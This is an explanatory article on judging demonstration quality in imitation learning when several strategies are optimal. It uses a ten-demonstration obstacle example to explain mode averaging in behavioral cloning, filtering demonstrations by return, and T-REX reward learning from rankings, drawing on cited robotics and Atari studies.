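# Judging the quality of demonstrations in imitation learning when several trajectories are optimal

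## Demonstrations, returns and tasks with more than one right answer

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task from examples of people doing it. A person steers a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records each situation and the person's commands, and an algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those commands. The approach suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can program. An early success was ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, whose small neural network turned camera images into steering commands. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) report that it drove across North America.

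A machine trained by imitation may copy whatever its demonstrators do badly. Practitioners therefore often score the demonstrations and drop those with low scores, or give them less weight in training. When a task has more than one right answer, a good but unusual demonstration can be scored as if it were an error. Whether this happens depends on what the score measures, and researchers disagree about what it should measure.

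### States, actions and returns

A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task, stored as a trajectory, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) up to a last step T. A state describes the situation at one moment (for a robot arm, for example, its joint angles and the position of a cup), and an action is the command the demonstrator gives in that state. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions, and is now usually a neural network.

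The usual measure for ranking demonstrations is the return, which comes from reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error. Each step of a trajectory earns a reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. Some authors multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A demonstration is suboptimal if its return is below the best achievable. Several trajectories can tie for the best return, in which case they are all optimal.

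The return is rarely available in imitation learning. Osa and colleagues give driving and knot-tying as examples of tasks that an expert can demonstrate well but whose reward is hard to write down. The return still exists, in the sense that some knots hold and others slip, but the learning algorithm receives only the states and actions.

### Behavioral cloning and compounding error

Behavioral cloning is the most direct way to learn from such records. It splits the trajectories into state-action pairs and trains a policy, by supervised learning, to predict the action from the state. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) formulate this as choosing the policy π that maximizes the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs. They assume that the demonstrations succeeded, but not that they were optimal.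 The sum doesn't include reward, so a pair from a clumsy demonstration counts as much as a pair from a skillful one. Clumsy demonstrations may even count more overall, since they tend to last longer and so contribute more pairs.

A cloned policy never copies perfectly, and its errors can compound. A small mistake puts the robot in a state that no demonstrator visited, where the policy has no example to follow and is more likely to err again and drift further off. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound for the case where the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator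 visits. Over T steps, the policy's total loss then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake, and each can add loss on up to T later steps. With 150 steps and one error per thousand decisions, the bound is 22.5, compared with 0.15 if each mistake affected only one step. This is the worst case, and some problems reach it.

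The standard remedy, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrains on the answers. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of it. However, DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer these queries, and people who score demonstrations mostly work with a finished dataset.

For robots, whose motor commands vary continuously, an imitator's error can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially, even though the expert is just as smooth and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. They also proved that plain behavioral cloning avoids this exponential growth when the expert's trajectories spread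 widely enough over the states. Some variety among demonstrations is therefore useful, and a scoring scheme that keeps only the most similar ones might lose that benefit.

### Ten demonstrations and an obstacle

In a small invented example of the scoring problem, a robot must steer round an obstacle by choosing one heading. With a heading of −1 it passes on the left, and with +1 it passes on the right. Both headings return 10. With any heading between −0.5 and +0.5, the robot hits the obstacle and the return is 0. Ten people each give one demonstration.

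| Demonstrations | Heading | Return | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 (left) | 10 | good |
| 3 | +1 (right) | 10 | good |
| 1 | −0.6 (careless) | 7 | mark down |

The careless demonstrator scrapes past on the left. A good score should mark down that demonstration without penalizing the other nine. The example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It also reduces a whole task to one state and one action, so it leaves out compounding error.

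The learner sees the heading column but not the return column. The careless heading is 0.4 from the six left-hand headings, while the three right-hand headings are 2 away from them. The one poor demonstration therefore looks far more like the majority than three of the good ones do.

### Why demonstrations disagree

Two people who act differently in the same state may be following different strategies that work equally well. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) define this case exactly in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. For a given state, the demonstrated actions fall into a finite number of sets with a gap of positive width between any two of them. Each set is a mode, and data with several modes are multimodal. In the example, the modes are a cluster around −1 and a point at +1. A standard case from robotics is an arm that can reach the same spot with its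 hand using quite different joint angles. Datres and colleagues call every mode a valid strategy, but this depends on their assumption that an expert produced the data. The definition doesn't involve reward, so a group of people who all made the same bad choice would also form a mode.

With random error, by contrast, demonstrators intend the same action but execute it differently, for example because a hand shakes or a gripper closes a moment late. *VILD* (2019), a method for demonstrators of mixed quality, models each person as having an optimal action in mind and carrying out a noisy version of it, with an amount of noise that depends on the person. If the noise isn't biased in any direction, averaging many attempts cancels it.

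Averaging doesn't correct for a demonstrator who consistently follows a worse strategy, such as always taking the long way round or always gripping the cup where it is likely to slip. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) lists inefficient, overly complex and brittle strategies among those that people demonstrate. One can model such a demonstrator as pursuing a slightly wrong goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), each demonstrator acts on the true reward plus a personal deviation from it. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) similarly combines a shared task reward with a personal one, but there the personal part represents a legitimate strategy. According to that paper's closing discussion, the same model might equally describe suboptimal behavior.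 The similarity between the two formulas suggests that faults and preferences are hard to tell apart.

Real data mix different strategies with errors. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 40 passers-by in a university building to use a robot arm to pick up a topping and pour it onto ice cream. The passers-by used several strategies and made many errors. Some errors were slips in operating the arm, and others came from people trying things out without a settled strategy.

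Missing information can also make demonstrations seem to disagree when they don't. Lazzati and colleagues describe people using a robot to open a drawer. On reaching the handle, the demonstrators paused for several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The state barely changed during the pause, so the recorded data contain both "wait" and "pull" in what looks like the same situation. A policy with no memory cannot tell whether to wait or pull, although everyone was following the same plan.

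### What the actions cannot settle

The same ten headings could be recorded in three different cases. In the original case, both sides return 10, and the right-hand demonstrations show a second good strategy. In the second, the ground on the right is rough and a pass there returns 6, so the same three people have chosen a worse strategy. In the third, all ten people meant to go left, but a faulty control reversed the steering three times and sent the robot over the rough ground. Any score that uses only states and actions must give the three right-hand demonstrations the same mark in every case, so it cannot be right both when the right side returns 10 and when it returns 6.

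The shape of the data gives some evidence of whether variation comes from error or choice. A continuous spread around one heading suggests imprecise control, while two tight clusters with nothing between them suggest a deliberate choice. Longer trajectories offer further clues, such as a missed grasp followed by a second try. But a gap between clusters shows only that there are alternatives, not how good each one is.

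Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behavior into two hidden parts: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. For every policy π and every reward R, there is some planner with p(R) = π, because a planner can ignore R and always output π. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. If p and R explain the behavior, then a planner that minimizes where p maximizes, paired with the reward −R, explains it about as simply. The ten headings therefore fit competent drivers who do not mind which side they take, drivers who wanted to go left and made three mistakes, and drivers who were trying to crash and kept failing.

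People reject the last story because they assume that drivers generally want to avoid obstacles and are fairly good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions like these, which observation alone cannot supply. Scoring demonstrations without the return also requires such assumptions, for example that most demonstrators know what they are doing or that good operators act predictably. These may well be true of a particular dataset, but collecting more demonstrations of the same kind would not test them, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the policy.

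*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in data from many demonstrators, where neither the people's expertise nor the optimality of their actions is observable. One of its criteria for comparing existing methods is whether they can handle structured suboptimality, meaning faults that follow a pattern. A method that treats all faults as random noise assumes their cause in advance.

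### The robomimic datasets

Much of the experimental work on demonstration quality relies on the robomimic collection, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues released in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Lazzati and colleagues tested their policies on four of its tasks in 2026. The simulated tasks include lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drink can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport) and assembling a frame to hang a wrench on (Tool Hang). People controlled the simulated arms remotely with smartphones while watching a video stream.

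For most tasks the Proficient-Human set holds 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator. The Multi-Human set, which leaves out Tool Hang, holds 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators. Mandlekar and colleagues labelled two operators Better, two Okay and two Worse, by the operators' experience. Transport takes two operators at a time, so its Multi-Human set consists instead of six pairings, such as Better with Worse. In a diagnostic set, Can-Paired, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions.

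Each demonstration takes its label from its operator, so even the best attempt by a Worse operator counts as Worse. The reward depends only on whether the task is complete. Without discounting, every completed demonstration therefore has the same return, however awkward it was. With discounting, the returns of completed demonstrations differ only according to speed. Mandlekar and colleagues do treat length as a proxy for quality, and on Square the average demonstration takes 185 steps in the Better group, 265 in the Okay group and 357 in the Worse group. Because their demonstrations are longer, the Worse operators supply about 44% of the state-action pairs that behavioral cloning learns from on Square, although they gave only a third of the demonstrations.

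The labels do correlate with policy success. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained plain behavioral cloning on 100 Square demonstrations from a single group, the policy succeeded in 59% of attempts with Better data, 27% with Okay data and 22% with Worse data. Adding the 100 Worse demonstrations to the 100 Better ones lowered success from 59% to 47%. For a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, the same addition raised success from 66% to 73%. The same demonstrations thus harmed one learner and helped another, which counts against the idea that quality is a fixed property of the data.

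Accurate prediction did not reliably indicate success either. Choosing the policy that best predicted held-out actions, or the last one trained, gave success rates between 10% and 100% below that of the best policy from the same run.

On Square, plain behavioral cloning had a 79% success rate with the 200 Proficient-Human demonstrations but only 53% with the 300 Multi-Human ones. Mandlekar and colleagues think the drop was most likely caused by "suboptimal and multimodal data", but the success rates do not show how much each property contributed. If the Worse operators' mistakes caused the drop, removing their demonstrations makes sense. If the six operators were solving the task in different but equally good ways, the demonstrations are fine and the problem is how the policy combines them.

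## How averaging over valid strategies breaks a policy

A policy can fail even though every demonstration it learned from succeeded. If behavioral cloning fits the ten headings in the obstacle example by least squares, the error is smallest at their average, −0.36, so the robot steers at that heading and hits the obstacle that all ten people avoided. The same problem undermines an obvious way of scoring demonstrations, which is to measure how far each one lies from the average.

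### Why least squares gives the mean action

For continuous commands, the simplest form of behavioral cloning minimizes the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Take a single state in which the demonstrators gave the actions a₁, …, aₙ. A deterministic policy outputs one number c there, and its average loss is

L(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − c)².

The derivative, −(2/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − c), is zero only when c equals the mean ā. Expanding the square around the mean shows what any other choice costs:

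L(c) = Var(a) + (ā − c)².

The variance does not depend on c, so the policy can reduce only the second term, which is zero when c = ā. A network flexible enough to treat each state separately therefore learns the conditional mean E[a | s], the average of the demonstrators' actions in state s.

In the example, the mean is (6 × (−1) + 3 × 1 − 0.6) / 10 = −0.36, and a policy that outputs it has a loss equal to the variance, 0.806. A policy that always passes on the left at −1 has a loss of 0.806 + 0.64² = 1.216, and one that always passes on the right has a loss of 2.656. Training therefore moves the policy away from both safe options and toward the crash. Removing the careless demonstration would not help, since the mean of the other nine is −0.33. Collecting more demonstrations in the same proportions would not change the mean.

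Checking the policy on held-out demonstrations would not expose the problem either. A policy that chose each heading as often as the demonstrators did would have an expected squared error of twice the variance, or 1.61, because its choice and the demonstrator's would vary independently. By this measure, it would look worse than the policy that always crashes. This may be partly why Mandlekar and colleagues found that accurate prediction of held-out actions was a poor guide to success.

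### Why a Gaussian policy does no better

Many policies output a probability distribution instead of a single action, and training maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the distribution is a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood of an action a is

(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant.

The best μ is again the mean action, whatever the value of σ. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) point out in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* that letting the network learn σ does not move the center. In the example, the fitted Gaussian peaks at −0.36 and has a standard deviation of 0.90. A robot that drew its heading from this distribution would hit the obstacle in about 39% of attempts.

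A policy averages over strategies when it is trained by maximum likelihood and its action distribution can have only one peak. Maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), where p is the demonstrators' distribution over actions and q is the policy's. The divergence is infinite if q gives no probability to an action the demonstrators took, but there is no such penalty for giving probability to actions nobody demonstrated. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an expert who takes actions a and b equally often. The learner must use one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that takes a and b with probability ε each and otherwise takes c, an action the expert never takes. The mixture has the lowest KL divergence because it is the only policy that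 covers both of the expert's actions.

Exchanging p and q gives the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes actions that the expert would not take. Ke and colleagues used this objective to train a policy that sticks to a single expert action, and they argue that imitating one mode is enough for many tasks. However, Osa and colleagues note that the reverse divergence is often hard to minimize, whereas maximizing likelihood is comparatively easy. The other way to avoid averaging is to use a policy that can represent several modes at once.

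### Variance within and between modes

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of disagreement in the data. If m is the mode that a demonstrator follows, then

Var(a | s) = E[Var(a | s, m)] + Var(E[a | s, m]).

The first term is the average spread of actions among people who follow the same strategy, and the second is the spread between the strategies' mean actions.

In the example, the left-hand mode contains seven headings, including the careless one, with a mean of −0.943 and a variance of 0.0196. The three right-hand headings are identical, so their variance is zero. The within-mode part of the total variance is therefore 0.7 × 0.0196 = 0.014, all of it due to the careless demonstration. The remaining 0.793 of the total 0.806 comes from the difference between the modes. Total variance is therefore a poor measure of how sloppy these demonstrators were, because almost all of it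 reflects which side they chose.

*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to argue for policies that select a mode first and then work out the exact action. Once the mode is fixed, the between-mode term disappears from the smallest achievable squared error. That error is measured only against demonstrations of the same mode, so the reduction does not by itself show that the robot will succeed more often. The paper's experiments give more direct evidence, with an average success rate across 18 simulated manipulation tasks of 0.72 with explicit mode selection and 0.56 without it.

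Real datasets rarely come with mode labels, and the modes may not be visible in individual actions. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found states from which their demonstrations took different routes even though the current actions overlapped, so they labelled each state by the robot's motion over the next eight steps and the positions of nearby obstacles. Clustering the current actions in states with such overlap could treat a difference in route as noise within one mode.

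### Distance from the average as a quality score

One simple way to find bad demonstrations is to rank them by squared distance from the mean action. This distance is also each demonstration's remaining loss after a least-squares policy has finished training, so discarding the demonstrations that the policy fits worst means discarding those farthest from the mean.

| Demonstrations | Heading | Return | Squared distance from the mean |
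|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (careless) | −0.6 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 6 (left) | −1 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 3 (right) | +1 | 10 | 1.85 |

The worst demonstration, the careless one, ranks first, and the three right-hand demonstrations rank last even though they are faultless. The careless demonstration ranks first because its error was toward the obstacle, where the mean also lies. If the error had been equally large in the other direction, giving a heading of −1.4, the careless demonstration would rank below the left-hand demonstrations but above the right-hand ones.

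Filtering by this score could still improve the policy. If a practitioner discards the three demonstrations furthest from the mean, the remaining seven average −0.943 and the robot clears the obstacle. A higher success rate after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the discarded demonstrations were bad. The filter also removes every example of passing on the right, which matters if something later blocks the left. Datres and colleagues make this objection about robot arms, where an obstacle or a joint limit can rule out the one remaining solution.

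Measuring each heading from the mean of its own mode would reverse the ranking. The careless demonstration would then score 0.118, the other left-hand ones 0.003 and the right-hand ones zero. But this requires knowing the modes, and if all three right-hand drivers made the same mistake, they would still score perfectly.

### Two targets and a claw machine

Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, tested averaging in a simulated navigation task. A point-like agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a square and can collect reward at either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. Entering a black square in the center ends the episode, so the agent has to commit to one target early. They generated 1,000 efficient trajectories to each target. Behavioral cloning with a Gaussian policy earned an average reward of 758 when trained on the top-left trajectories alone, 779 on the bottom-right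 ones alone, and 0.22 on both sets together. Their method, adversarial behavioral cloning, trains a second network to distinguish demonstrated actions from the policy's and uses that network's output in place of the usual loss. This tends to draw the policy toward one mode, and the method earned 758 on the combined data.

In this experiment, two datasets that were each good enough for near-identical performance became useless when combined. Scoring each trajectory separately by its return would have given no reason to remove any of them.

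In another test, Hudson and colleagues produced much the same collapse with data that really were bad. They added 100 trajectories of random actions to 200 trajectories from a trained controller for a simulated hopping robot. The average reward from behavioral cloning fell from 631 to 10, while the adversarial method still reached 527. Random actions shift the mean much as a second strategy does, so one cannot tell from a policy's collapse alone whether the added demonstrations were worthless or merely different.

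Pearce and colleagues illustrated the same problem with a simulated arcade claw machine. The policy receives an overhead picture of one or more toys and succeeds if it chooses a point on a toy. Each training example pairs a picture with a random point on one of its toys, so every demonstration succeeds. With two toys in the picture, a least-squares policy can choose the empty space between them. Dividing each coordinate into bins and predicting the two coordinates separately avoids this averaging, but the policy can then combine the horizontal position of one toy with the vertical position of the other and miss both.

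The 2023 illustration was mainly visual, but Machado and Antonelo (2026) repeated it with measurements in *Diffusion-2BC*. They trained on 20,000 examples with 32×32-pixel images, then drew 300 actions for each of seven new images and measured the distance to the nearest toy. The mean distance was 4.02 for the least-squares policy and between 0.61 and 0.68 for diffusion policies. Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action, so different starting noise can lead to different toys.

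The same effect occurs with longer paths. Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, in which a policy receives one image and outputs a complete 60-step path. A deterministic policy failed every attempt on all four. The same kind of policy also never succeeded on a physical robot task in which it could grasp tissue in either of two ways.

### When the average does no harm

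Averaging is harmful only if the average action is bad. If the obstacle were narrow enough for a heading of −0.36 to clear it, the least-squares policy would succeed. Averaging also helps by cancelling unbiased hand tremor. Hudson and colleagues write that "in many instances, predicting the mean will suffice."

*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) varied these conditions in a controlled obstacle task. It compared five kinds of policy that sample their actions with a regression policy that minimized absolute error, which gives the median action instead of the mean. With one demonstrated route, the difference in success rate was close to zero. With two routes, the sampling policies' success rate was 72 percentage points higher, with a wide 95% interval of 32 to 93 points. The difference vanished when the path midway between the two routes also reached the goal. It shrank when a small offset in the starting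 position indicated which route to take, because the demonstrations no longer disagreed in the same state.

Switching to the median doesn't always solve the problem. It would work in the ten-demonstration example, where the median is −1 because most people went left. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies robot policies that also take language instructions, suggests that absolute error may lead a policy to the "median mode" and so smooth out noise. But if five people went left at −1 and five went right at +1, every heading from −1 to +1 would have the same absolute error, including those that hit the obstacle. Which loss works better also depends on the task. On a simulated task of pushing two blocks into target zones, Yang measured a success rate of 0.68 with squared error and 0.10 with absolute error.

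How often the policy replans from a new observation can matter just as much. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task in which a robot arm starts from a fixed position and must pass six obstacles. It has 24 valid routes, with four human demonstrations of each. In Yang's experiments, a squared-error policy never succeeded on this task when it planned ten steps at a time, but always succeeded when it replanned every two steps. Replanning probably helps because small movements soon bring the arm closer to some routes than to others, and the average action in the new state then favors those routes.

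Machado and Antonelo note that a finite network may settle on one mode instead of learning the exact conditional mean. They trained driving policies on 34 routes through a simulated town without telling the policies which way to turn. From a given start, the least-squares policy repeated a single path. Its best average distance was 125 units, compared with 52 for a plain diffusion policy and 305 for a diffusion policy trained with an additional regression loss. A deterministic policy should repeat its path from the same start anyway, so the repetition does not prove that the network had settled on a mode. The distances do show that a policy limited to one action per state can outperform one that can represent several.

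Yang did not reproduce the controlled result on other tasks. Predictions based on the data's multimodality failed for all six robomimic datasets tested. Averaging therefore cannot be assumed to explain the lower success rate that Mandlekar and colleagues found on Square with demonstrations from several operators.

### Switching strategies in mid-task

A policy that samples one of several modes can avoid averaging them and still fail by switching between them from step to step. Suppose the approach to the obstacle takes five steps and both sides remain open throughout. If the policy chooses left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of its earlier choices, it keeps to one side all the way with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. Most of its paths therefore resemble no demonstration, even though each choice matches the demonstrators' proportions.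 In practice, a step to the left usually makes left more likely at the next step, so switching should be rarer than this.

Peng and colleagues compared both kinds of failure in an October 2026 navigation study. A planner with access to the whole map produced about 10,000 trajectories around random obstacles in a space five meters square. The learned policies received only the nearby part of the map. The team tested the policies on 250 cases with familiar numbers of obstacles and on 30 new maps. They also counted jumps, meaning steps on which the commanded heading changed by more than 30 degrees.

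| Policy | Success, familiar cases | Success, new maps | Collisions, new maps | Jumps per 100 steps, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares cloning | 42.8% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Behavior Transformer | 34.8% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 1.80 |
| Diffusion policy | 42.7% | 18.7% | 81.3% | 3.24 |
| Candidate modes | 96.5% | 95.2% | 2.6% | 0.51 |

The Behavior Transformer groups the demonstrated actions into clusters and chooses among them. Both it and the diffusion policy can represent several modes, but on new maps they collided about as often as the least-squares cloning policy. The least-squares policy moved smoothly into obstacles, as one would expect from averaging. The other two changed direction more abruptly, which suggests switching between modes. Peng and colleagues caution that they did not prove these explanations for each collision, although the explanations fit the numbers.

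The paper's own policy computes the available passages from the positions of nearby obstacles, selects one using its previous choice as an input, and produces an action for that passage. A single network that received the list of passages but did not have to select one succeeded in only 25.8% of familiar cases and 10.7% of new ones, so the selection step matters. However, the full policy also had a geometric direction as an extra training target, which helped keep it clear of obstacles. Without that target, it succeeded in 70.4% of familiar cases and on 62.0% of new maps, so only part of the gap in the table is due to averaging and switching.

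A rule that always headed for the passage nearest the goal, with no memory of its last choice, succeeded in 79.2% of familiar cases. In one failure, it switched passages 42 times in 108 steps before colliding. The learned policy finished the same case in 103 steps with 8 switches.

Many robot policies reduce switching between strategies by predicting a chunk of several future actions and carrying out part of it before planning again. They can still switch from one chunk to the next, and *IntentVLA* (2026) describes cases in which two neighboring chunks are each plausible but follow different intentions. The paper measures how much successive chunks differ where they overlap in time. Giving the policy a recent history of images lowered the 90th percentile of this difference from 0.298 to 0.233. The history helps the robot keep to one route within a run while still allowing different routes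 on different runs.

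## Quality as return: scoring and ranking demonstrations by outcome

The most direct way to judge a demonstration is by its result. Return doesn't measure style, so a pass on the left and a pass on the right score the same if both earn 10, however far apart their headings are. Ranking the ten demonstrations by return puts them in the right order, with nine tied at 10 and the careless one last at 7, whereas ranking them by distance from the mean put the careless one first.

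Return also adds information that the actions lack. If the ground on the right were rough and a pass there returned 6, the same method would rank the three right-hand demonstrations below the careless one. On this view, other quality scores are substitutes for the return, worth using only when nobody recorded it. Returns are usually not recorded, so most methods of this kind use weaker information, such as a ranking, a coarse label or a guess about which trajectories are worse.

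### Filtering by logged return

Simulators and games often log the reward at every step, so a practitioner can sort the trajectories by return, keep the best and clone them. *Decision Transformer* (2021) calls this percentile behavior cloning and tries it with the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of time steps, ordered by the return of their episode. On D4RL, a large public collection of simulated control data, the filter matched or beat offline reinforcement learning methods, which also learn from a fixed dataset but use the rewards in more elaborate ways. On a set of games with less data, the paper's own method usually did better than the filter by learning from every trajectory. The right percentage is also hard to know in advance, since it could only be found by running the resulting policies in the environment.

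Filtering works less well when good trajectories are scarce. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares it with a method that trains on all the data and then conditions the policy on an expert-level return. On datasets that included expert trajectories, filtering averaged 104.3 on D4RL's normalized scale and the other method averaged 102.9. On data saved from an agent's training, filtering averaged 59.7 and the other method 67.0. The paper attributes the gap to the best tenth of a poor dataset still varying too much in quality for simple imitation. Filtering is still used as a simple baseline, for example in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), which keeps the top x% of trajectories by final return in tasks with sparse rewards.

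A percentage is a risky cut-off when many trajectories tie. In the ten-demonstration example, keeping the top 90% removes only the careless demonstration, but keeping the top 50% means choosing five of the nine tied demonstrations. If the sorting program leaves ties in their original order and the left-hand drivers went first, the filter keeps five left-hand demonstrations and drops every right-hand one. A fixed threshold, such as a return of at least 10, avoids this.

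Even a perfect filter does not solve the averaging problem. A least-squares policy trained on the nine good demonstrations still crashes. Anyone who judged quality scores by whether such a policy succeeds would therefore wrongly conclude that distance from the mean is a better score than return.

### When every demonstration counts as a success

Many robot datasets record only whether the task was completed. If the log for the obstacle example contained only "cleared" or "crashed", all ten demonstrations would score the same, which is right for the two routes but not for the careless demonstration. The completed demonstrations in robomimic have this problem.

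Discounting breaks such ties in favor of the faster demonstration. Suppose completing the Square task earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. A demonstration of 185 steps, the average for the Better operators, then returns 0.16, while one of 357 steps, the average for the Worse operators, returns 0.03. This separates the groups, but it would also penalize a sound strategy that takes longer, such as approaching slowly to avoid knocking the nut over. Whether slowness is a fault depends on what the task was meant to reward, and someone has to decide that before using returns to judge quality.

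### T-REX: from a ranking to a reward

People who cannot put a number on a demonstration can often say which of two is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings to learn a reward function. Their method, T-REX, needs only the states of each trajectory and not the actions. (Confidence-based methods use rankings too, but to estimate how likely each action is to be optimal.)

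T-REX starts from trajectories ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a predicted reward r̂(s) to each state, and the predicted return Ĵ(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of these rewards. For a pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the method takes the probability of that order to be

P(τⱼ better than τᵢ) = exp Ĵ(τⱼ) / (exp Ĵ(τᵢ) + exp Ĵ(τⱼ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The network learns by minimizing −log P over the ranked pairs, which is the same as minimizing

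log(1 + exp(−(Ĵ(τⱼ) − Ĵ(τᵢ)))).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two predicted returns, and it falls as the better trajectory's predicted return rises relative to the other's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy from scratch to maximize the learned reward. This avoids mode averaging because training favors actions with a high predicted reward and does not push the policy toward the average of two such actions.

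Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues trained on thousands of shorter clips, each ranked by the demonstration it came from. Some of these rankings are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good passage. For most of the Atari games, they also required the clip from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one, so that the network would not have to compare the end of a bad game with the beginning of a good one.

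The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents and were ranked by their true returns. The results below include the main failures. The robot figures are distances traveled, and the game figures are scores from the best of three training runs.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot), worst demonstrations | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Hopper (robot), worst demonstrations | 3.7 | 15.1 |
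| Ant (robot), better demonstrations | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Breakout (game) | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert (game) | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest (game) | 600 | 747 |
| Hero (game) | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. On Q*bert, however, the learned reward correlated poorly with the real score. The policy did well because it found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for scoring points. A successful policy therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward would grade demonstrations correctly.

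T-REX does not need a perfect ranking. On Hopper, it still worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. In another test, paid online workers watched pairs of game videos and voted on which was better. The majority vote matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

A reward model for a task with several strategies must be able to represent more than one good region. In the obstacle example, a correct ranking places each of the nine good demonstrations above the careless one. A network that can score every heading separately will rank both −1 and +1 above −0.6. But if the predicted reward has to be proportional to the heading, the best fit to the same data has a slope of about +0.59, which ranks all six left-hand demonstrations below the careless one. The slope is positive because the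 right-hand headings are 1.6 from the careless heading and the left-hand ones are only 0.4 from it, so the right-hand ones have more influence on the fit.

### Ranking two demonstrations that are equally good

The ten demonstrations form 45 pairs, but only nine pairs contain a better and a worse demonstration. The other 36 are ties, and 18 of those pair a left-hand demonstration with a right-hand one. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so the result depends on how the annotators and programmers handle the tied pairs.

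Brown and colleagues left a pair out of the training data when the workers' votes tied or "Not Sure" was the most common answer. Dropping ties is mostly harmless here. If gradient descent starts with equal scores for all headings and trains on the nine remaining pairs, the left and right scores both move further above the careless score without limit, while the left score settles log 2, or about 0.69, above the right. This small gap arises only because the left heading appears in twice as many comparisons.

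With human players' recordings, the team also removed demonstrations that had the same score as another, treating them as duplicates. In the obstacle example, that would leave one good demonstration and the careless one. Two demonstrations that reach the same score by different routes are not duplicates. Removing one of them matters little for learning from a ranking, which needs differences in return, but it would be a bad way to build a dataset for cloning.

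Annotators who must pick a winner cause more trouble. Let Δ be the predicted return of a left-hand pass minus that of a right-hand one. If a single annotator, forced to choose, picks the left, the loss for that pair is

log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is −1/(1 + exp Δ). This is negative for every Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even though the true difference is zero. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Nothing in the loss itself stops the gap from growing, but early stopping, a penalty on large weights or a contrary label can.

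If a second annotator picks the right route, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + log(1 + exp Δ), which is smallest at Δ = 0, so balanced labels recover the tie. In general, if a share p of the labels favors the left, the gap settles at log(p/(1 − p)). If annotators chose the left 70% of the time because they think of it as the normal way round, the gap would be 0.85, and the more popular route would be scored as better even though both return 10.

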